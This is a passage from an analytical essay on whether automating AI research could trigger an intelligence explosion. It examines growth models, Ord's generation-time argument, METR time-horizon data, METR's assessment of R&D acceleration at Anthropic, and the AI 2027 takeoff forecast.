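If *C* stays roughly constant, this reduces to the first equation, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^*λ*, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^*β*, because ideas are harder to find. Growth therefore explodes if *λ* is greater than *β* and slows if *λ* is smaller.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of both parameters for AI research from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines *r* differently, as *λ*/*β*, but this ratio also passes 1 exactly when *λ* equals *β*. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the ratio for three areas of AI research lie between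 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, and for two of the areas the 90% range extends well below 1.

On average, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of *A* therefore raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent improvements in training efficiency. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today. Progress that takes a year at the present pace would then take about five weeks.

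By the same arithmetic, this model soon breaks down. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 19. In the model, then, progress is ten times as fast in month 17 and infinitely fast two months later. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models fail in the limit, and that economists have tested them only against growth of a few percent a year.

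The estimate of *λ* is also suspicious. In Jones's model it can't exceed 1, because extra researchers get in each other's way. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers raises progress 2.6-fold. A plausible reason for the high estimate is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers in the years Ho and Whitfill studied, so they may have attributed to researchers some gains that came from computing power. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make the ratio look too high. If we lower *λ* to 1 but keep the same ratio, *β* falls to 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. The high *λ* therefore makes little difference to the timing if the ratio is right, but it is a reason to doubt the ratio.

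### Each trip around the loop takes time

Ord's main correction is that AI improves in steps, because someone has to find each improvement, train a new model, test it and put it to work. In all of these equations, improvement is instead continuous, so any slight gain immediately speeds up further development. Ord compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The sound has to cross the room before the microphone can amplify it again, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to hear, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

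Ord calls the length of one round of the loop the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, singular growth is impossible, no matter how much each round contributes. A loop with six-month rounds completes 20 rounds in ten years, and 20 finite improvements add up to a finite total. Singular growth is also impossible if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which computer speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Suppose AI takes over the work of making them faster, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and then a quarter. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on approaches four, so the speed would become infinite after four years.

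If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips, computers still reach 16 times their original speed after three years and nine months, just as they do in Solomonoff's version. Three months later, the speed is infinite in Solomonoff's version and 32 times the original in the version with a floor. From then on, the speed in the version with a floor doubles four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase, and reaches 512 times the original by the end of year five. This is enormously fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth. Nobody could have told the two versions apart from the first 45 months of data.

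Ord generalizes this into a theorem with two conditions. Growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. The condition on time can fail even if the generations become arbitrarily short. If they last one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their sum has no limit. The first thousand generations take about 7.5 years, the first million about 14, and there is no date by which infinitely many have taken place. If they last 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into less than 20 months.

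The condition on improvement, by contrast, is easy to meet. With those shorter rounds, *A* reaches infinity even if each round adds only 1 to it, or a shrinking amount such as 1/*n* in round *n*. So an explosion in the strict sense depends almost entirely on the rounds getting shorter rather than more productive. This runs against the intuition in Good's argument that the machines' growing intelligence drives the explosion.

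Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which forecasters quote more often. If every round lasts six months and successive rounds multiply *A* by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from six months to three months, then to six weeks, then to about three weeks, and it keeps falling towards zero. Growth is much faster than exponential, yet *A* is finite on every date. The same is true of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, if the pattern continues. Anyone who knew only the economists' equation would mistake either pattern for the start of a singularity.

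Even without delays, some equations give growth between exponential and singular. Ord's example is d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log(*A*), which could hold if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grows. Only a very narrow range of cases in continuous models produces this in-between growth, but Ord considers it the default once the loop includes delays.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI improving AI with the rate at which research gets harder, much as epidemiologists use a reproduction number to tell whether an outbreak will spread. If each improvement leads to another 0.8 times as large in the next cycle, the gains die out after adding up to five times the original, but if it leads to one 1.2 times as large, the gains keep growing. Once research is very fast, though, the length of the development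 cycle limits this amplification, and the growing difficulty of research can later end it.

### How an explosion might unfold

Ord thinks the time between generations of AI is very unlikely to fall anywhere near zero. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades to design. Improving a model's main training takes months, while improving its scaffold (the ordinary software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) can take seconds. But each of these quick loops improves only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold while the model stays the same will probably soon run out of useful changes.

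If this is right, an intelligence explosion would go through four phases. At first, humans do all the research and *A* grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI does more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, *A* levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

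AI's self-improvement could level off far below perfect intelligence. Ord lists several possible limits, including the maximum performance of silicon chips or neural networks and a lack of training data on things people never write down. Writers who imagine the process ending in an all-knowing machine assume that no limit stops it sooner.

None of these phases requires a discontinuity, but the steep phase might still pass within a couple of years. The pace afterwards depends on the minimum generation time, which nobody has measured. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. This seems sensible because the laboratories must already know these figures, while outsiders mostly have to guess.

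He also warns against reading too much into the returns that laboratories observe. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the loop, and weak returns can be followed by strong ones. A measured *r* above 1 is evidence for an explosion and a measured *r* below 1 is evidence against, but neither is conclusive.

### More researchers or better ones?

The derivation of *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β* treated *A* as efficiency. An AI that becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of itself on the same chips, but each copy is no smarter. Ord points out that this describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since an AI that can make itself more efficient could also work on making itself smarter.

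Running many copies may help less than the equation implies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT models, which is hard to believe. More copies don't help with a task that none of them can do, so the paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

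This could also make an explosion more likely. Chan and colleagues note that if even a huge number of mediocre researchers can't replace a genius, the equation undervalues gains in capability. They also point out that the existing estimates of *r* come from improvements in the cost of training an AI, while the number of automated researchers a company can afford depends on the cost of running one. Nobody knows whether the two costs respond to research effort in the same way.

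What "explosive" means also depends on the choice of measure. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of playing strength, so a program whose rating rises by the same amount every year is improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Its progress is linear in rating and exponential in odds. Ord shows that a change of scale can also change whether growth is faster than exponential. It usually doesn't change whether growth is singular, meaning that it goes to infinity in a finite time, because the logarithm of something that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

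The exception is a measure that can go to infinity while another measure of the same thing reaches a ceiling. Suppose an AI improves from one mistake in 100 tasks to one in a million. The number of tasks between mistakes has risen 10,000-fold, but the success rate has only gone from 99% to 99.9999%. If the AI stops making mistakes altogether, the first measure becomes infinite, but this only means that the success rate has reached 100%.

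Ord applies this to METR's time horizon, probably the most widely quoted measure of AI progress. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kind of professional computer work METR tests, however long the task. It might still be bad at learning on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity, and another AI might do much harder work. So a sharp rise in the time horizon doesn't show that superhuman AI has arrived.

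Effective compute, the measure in Davidson's 2023 model, has a similar weakness. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI good at work that nobody knows how to score.

### Forethought's estimates

Davidson now works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Most of its work on this subject concerns software intelligence explosions, in which AI improves its own algorithms and training data while the stock of chips stays fixed. Software matters most in the near term because a company can start using better software almost at once, while a chip factory takes years to build.

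Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that such an explosion is a serious possibility. They found that AI software had probably been improving faster than the number of researchers had been growing. In their model, this means the feedback is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research. The first AI that could fully automate AI development might then produce far more advanced systems within months, on the same chips.

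Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how far the explosion would go from four main quantities: how much the first fully automated research system speeds up software progress, the returns to research, how far software is from its limits, and how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. They give about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate from chips and software combined, so software alone would have to match the progress that both have been producing.

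Davidson and Houlden illustrate such figures with an example from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company begins with 30,000 AIs at the level of top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. After a million-fold improvement in software, it might have 30 million AIs that think 120 times as fast as a person. Each would also be more capable than the best human expert, by about three times the gap between that expert and a median expert.

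Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. The weakest input is their estimate of how far software is from its limits, which they got by asking various people how much further efficiency could improve. In an online discussion of the paper, Davidson described these estimates as especially speculative and acknowledged that a much wider range would be reasonable. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely, but also small ones, since the true limits could be close.

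### Several loops at once

A software loop that is too weak to sustain itself alone might keep going with help from other industries. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in either software or chips leads, one round later, to a further 0.6% improvement in each. Either loop would fade on its own, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if software and chips both start with a 1% improvement, each gains 1.2% in the next round and 1.44% in the one after that.

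In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build this idea into a full economic model, in which research in each sector raises the productivity of research in the others. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which better technology raises economic output and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

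In their simple simulation, fitted to recent trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5% of research elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Ord's correction applies here, because a model can reach infinity only if the generation time can shrink toward zero. The six years are better read as the time until the model fails. The 5% is more informative, because it suggests that a software explosion might need only a little automation of research in the rest of the economy.

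*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also includes a version of its model with several developers. In that version, improvements that spread between developers keep the whole field accelerating, even though none of them could sustain the acceleration alone. Outsiders who looked at each company separately might then find nothing alarming.

### What might hold it back

The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that research needs experiments, which need computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about twenty million top researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers each. If the computing power for experiments stays the same, each automated researcher would get less than a thousandth of what a human researcher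 has now, so most would be waiting to run their experiments.

More efficient algorithms may not solve this. They reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, but they also make the largest training runs more powerful. If a useful experiment has to be, say, a hundredth the size of the largest run, then a tenfold gain in efficiency makes the necessary experiment ten times as large, and a company can run no more of them than before. According to Chan and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in this way, at least on the limited data available. It is not known whether they do. Some results from small experiments carry over to large models, and better research might increase the number that do.

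Training runs are a further obstacle, because the largest can take three months or more. That is close to the three-month floor in the version of Solomonoff's example above, and longer than the about eleven weeks that the third doubling would take in Chan and colleagues' calculation. But a single run can deliver more than one doubling, and companies can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, so the floor may be lower than the length of a run suggests. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence on how far this can go.

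Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, applies the same kind of objection to science and engineering in general. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), he simulates an agent that makes discoveries by choosing hypotheses and testing them. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses but can't test them any faster. If one agent picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time and another does 10% of the time, and both otherwise choose at random, the first can be at most nine times as fast. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to make every discovery in the simulated physical world, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

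Much of that gap follows from Luuk's assumptions. He set each physical test to take 100 times as long as a digital one and had the agent run its tests one after another. A real superhuman AI could run many at once or find quicker ways to get the same information. But his basic point is sound, since intelligence alone can't make a cell culture grow overnight. He also accepts that purely digital work largely avoids this problem, and AI research is mostly digital. His objection is therefore stronger against the idea that superhuman AI would transform medicine or manufacturing within weeks than against an explosion in AI software.

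Tasks that AI can't do may also slow the loop. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their present speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. For research to go a hundred times as fast, AI would have to do at least 99% of the work. This is why Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks only if automation keeps advancing fast enough. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be automated last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists modelling research taste and vision, roughly the sense of which problems are worth working on, as work economists have yet to do.

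Chan and colleagues judge that AI doesn't yet contribute enough for the loop to keep accelerating by itself, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. Overall, the evidence makes a software explosion plausible but leaves its size very uncertain. The historical estimates favour acceleration, but they come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly and people did nearly all of the research, and neither would be true during a software explosion.

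Even if bottlenecks keep AI progress from exploding, it might still be fast. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the feedback loop goes no further. Progress would follow the same curve as before at ten times the pace, without a singularity. Each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, and a company six months behind the leader would be five years behind by today's standards. Ord thinks this alone could be dangerously fast, because safety research, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to respond would probably not speed up as much.

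## Do measurements show a break in the pace of AI progress?

METR calculates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, then having the model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve of success against task length. The time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's results for several well-known models. The last column below shows the doubling time that each result implies when compared with the one above it.

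| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Four models can't establish a trend, but METR's fits to many more point the same way. When it updated its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Those rates equal growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The shortest period also contains the fewest models, so its figure depends most on a few good results. In June, *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a slower recent pace of one doubling about every four months, or about eightfold growth a year. The time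 horizon has almost certainly grown faster since 2024 than before, though how much faster is less clear.

### Where the time horizon stops working

METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks in its original set took people about 16 hours. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to half, so METR has to extend the curve beyond its data.

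Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure in spring 2026, so METR reported only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's score on a different measure into a time horizon and got 87 hours. At a doubling time of 89 days, the gap between 16 and 87 hours equals about seven months of progress. METR's tasks can't show which figure is closer to the truth, so its data are least informative about the newest models, where a break would appear first.

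A long time horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a long stretch of someone's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic checks.

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate, but METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The result would also be very sensitive to faulty tasks. If a design mistake made one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect model would score only 99%. The 50% and 80% time horizons have followed very similar trends, which is some evidence that the growth doesn't depend on the chosen success rate.

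The trend may also not hold outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. Much of this data was less robust than the original study's, so the software trend is still the best supported, and by itself it is weak evidence about other fields, such as legal work.

### A steeper line since 2024

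Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has a broader measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the index combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, into one score. This helps because a single benchmark stops being informative once models can answer nearly all of its questions.

The best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. It rose from 150 in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, to 167 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. The index therefore shows one change of pace in 2024 and roughly steady progress since. In an intelligence explosion, the line should have kept getting steeper. But, as with chess ratings, a straight line on this scale could be a steep curve on another.

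Epoch tested for acceleration by fitting several kinds of curve, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to part of the data and checking how well each predicted the rest. This makes a flexible curve less likely to score best just by fitting noise. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks.

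Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's first, o1, was fully released in December 2024, eight months after the estimated change of pace. Either the estimate is several months too early, which is quite possible with so few data points, or something else contributed. Either way, the faster trend began when AI was doing little of the research that produced it. A change of pace is therefore weak evidence for recursive self-improvement without separate evidence about its cause.

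### When one score leaps

Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6 but represented more than eight months' worth of progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks. But outside estimates that Todd cites put the model on the existing trend on Epoch's own index.

The model may have improved most at the kinds of work that Anthropic chooses to test, which would make the leap partly a result of the choice of tests. Or Anthropic may have used much more computing power to train it. The gain would then be real, but other companies could match it by spending more, without needing a new idea.

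Even if the higher figure is right, Mythos Preview was only about six months ahead of the trend. In its study of historical jumps, AI Impacts recorded only those worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but that standard is very hard to meet for a measure that grows this fast. Ten years at METR's long-run rate is nearly 19 doublings, which would take a 12-hour time horizon to about 4.8 million hours, or more than two thousand years of full-time work. A jump far too small to meet AI Impacts' standard could still change what people use AI for.

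Scoring rules can also produce leaps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if it does all of them correctly. If it has a 90% chance of getting each step right, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. When researchers score only finished tasks, a rise of nine percentage points in per-step accuracy appears as a change from nearly useless to fairly reliable.

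Researchers argued in 2022 and 2023 over "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear abruptly once language models reached a certain size. Critics replied that much of the abruptness disappeared if the models got partial credit. Partial credit does help with prediction, because it can reveal an improvement before a model completes any whole tasks. But someone who needs a correct 20-step calculation can do little with 18 correct steps. A model can therefore become useful suddenly even if its underlying skill rose steadily, as in Yudkowsky's examples of thresholds.

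Some apparent leaps are just exponential growth. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. According to Tom's Hardware, the speedup rose from roughly 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. That is a 17-fold rise in 11 months, or one doubling every 2.7 months, close to the recent pace of METR's time horizon. The test covers one small part of training a model, so the result doesn't mean that research went 52 times as fast.

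### What researchers say about their own productivity

If AI were speeding up AI research, staff at AI companies should be among the first to notice. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems. Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Tom's Hardware points out that these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

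In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) tried to correct for this. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the figures still imply a 2.3- to 2.7-fold productivity gain. But the note lists several reasons why the true gain could be lower. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same task. Researchers may also be producing a lot of code that they wouldn't have bothered to write before, perhaps in some cases because they enjoy it, and that code may be worth only 5–20% as much as normal code.

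Surveys are no better as evidence. Anthropic said in April that its staff were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, but that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. Redwood Research doubts both claims in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and expects that progress would much more than double if staff worked 40 times as fast. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample.

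Anthropic's two figures imply a very weak link between individual productivity and the company's progress. If the pace of progress rises with productivity to some power *e*, and a 40-fold productivity gain doubles the pace, then 40^*e* = 2 and *e* is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by about 30%. This exponent, which plays the same role as *λ* in Jones's model, is well below the value of 0.5 that describes heavy duplication of work. Either the returns to research labour are unusually poor, perhaps because computing power for experiments is scarce, or the staff were much less than four times as productive.

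### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, a small METR team examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

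The central figure comes from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, and other choices give quite different results. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report the main alternatives.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
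| Anthropic's index, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier published figure, without those models | 1.7 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

The 1.4 is the most important of these for judging the whole field. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the doubling could be Anthropic returning to a normal pace or catching up with its rivals. But outsiders can't see as much of what happens inside other companies, and figures based on those companies' released models may miss a recent acceleration.

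Unreleased models also affect whether the record looks like a jump or a faster trend. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. That is hard to argue once the internal models are included, because they continue to rise steeply after the step. This pattern of a step followed by a steep rise resembles Grace's tentative observation that historical jumps often began a faster trend. Anthropic finished training three of the internal models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Because such models are unreleased, the public can be several months late in seeing a change of pace.

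METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this estimate implies that it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI assistance.

In informal polls in October, staff said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. But they fit the earlier calculation. If a 12-fold gain in productivity raised progress from 1.2 to 2 times the old pace, the exponent is about 0.2, close to the 0.19 implied by Anthropic's claims in April. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling the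 pace from here would require a further gain of about 32-fold in staff productivity. This is only a weak reason to doubt that the feedback loop is about to run away, because the relationship could change completely once AI can carry out whole research projects without waiting for people.

The public can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR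 takes no payment for its work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

### A threshold that nobody saw being crossed

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning sign. The company must observe or expect two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must be likely to bring further acceleration.

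In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, though it thought AI had helped to sustain it since. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, but the uncertainty is too wide to distinguish that from 2.

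On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) compares successive versions of the filing. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened in the past. In the 10 November version, Anthropic bases its decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed in current models. The filing doesn't give a size or date for the expected acceleration.

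The determination is therefore partly a forecast, and any bias in it could go either way. A company preparing to sell shares has an interest in appearing to progress quickly, but it also has reasons not to declare that it has crossed its own safety threshold. It matters more that a company with all the internal data recognised an acceleration only afterwards. Benchmarks show a faster trend only after the research that produced it is finished, so even a sharp break could be hard to see at the time.

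### How strong is the loop?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* divides the feedback into separate effects to assess whether together they are strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The most uncertain link is how much improvements in AI speed up the discovery of better algorithms. The paper suggests values for its parameters, but two of its co-authors, writing for METR (2026), call them "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but they also can't show that one is under way.

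Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical, arguing that AI can automate only a narrow part of research and that building leading models is growing more complex. It also draws on an older argument that patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900, suggesting diminishing returns to human creativity. The patent figures are weak evidence about AI, since technology improved enormously after 1900 despite the decline. The objection about automation is stronger, and partly matches what METR heard from staff at Anthropic, who said that AI mainly sped up research by assisting people, though there were signs that it would soon do more on its own. McCandlish took METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

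METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would stop further progress within the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. According to Zvi, some METR staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. They had no obvious wish to find one, which makes the finding that progress accelerated somewhat more credible, though the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

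### Does use set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects depend on its spread through firms and institutions. They argue that this spread is usually much slower than invention. If they are right, Epoch's index could rise steeply while most workplaces change gradually over decades.

METR's evidence on messy tasks supports part of this argument. If models do worse when instructions are vague or when someone judges the whole result, firms can't simply hand a day's work to a model with a 12-hour time horizon. They have to reorganise the work, check the output and decide who is responsible for mistakes. These steps take time even if the next model arrives in three months.

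AI companies are the main exception. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from at most a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, so diffusion there took little more than a year. Anthropic is an unusually easy case because its engineers built the tool and understand its faults, but Anthropic is also where the feedback loop would operate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for the economy as a whole than for AI capability. But if most firms adopt AI slowly, a shortage of money could eventually hold back research too, because AI companies need paying customers or willing investors to keep buying chips.

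## How long do forecasters expect the transition to take?

Forecasters choose two levels of AI ability and estimate the time between them. Davidson measures from when AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them. Others measure from when AI has taken over the coding at an AI company to when it is far better than any human at everything. Two people can therefore agree on what will happen and when, but still give different lengths for the transition.

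The choice of starting point alone can add almost two years to a forecast of how long takeoff will last. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a simple calculation of when AI will automate coding. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI already doubles the speed of software engineers at leading companies, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that AI could replace the engineers once it makes them 20 times as fast. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A takeoff measured from August 2026 is therefore that much longer than one measured from the point when AI has automated coding.

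### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known estimate of the length accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the group published in April 2025 about an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide the takeoff into three steps between four milestones:

- A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding work of the company's best programmer 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 copies for every human researcher on 5% of its computing power.
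- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at the company. The gap is a ratio, so if the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, this AI's work is worth 16 times the best researcher's.
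- Artificial superintelligence has a lead of that kind over the best professionals in every cognitive task.

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first guess how long human researchers would need with no help from AI and no additional computing power for training. They then guess how much AI speeds up research at the start and end of the step. The last column below comes from a simplified version of their calculation, in which research speed rises by the same percentage with each equal portion of the work.

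| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.9 months |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast fits 118 years of human research into about ten months. Their simulations, which draw each number from a range, give a median of 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028. But the 80% range for the last milestone runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the takeoff could last anywhere from three months to more than 70 years. Their 80% range for how long humans working alone would need for the last step is 2.4 years to a million years. They acknowledge that they rely heavily on intuition, and with ranges this wide,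 the one-year figure is better evidence of their intuitions than of how AI will develop.

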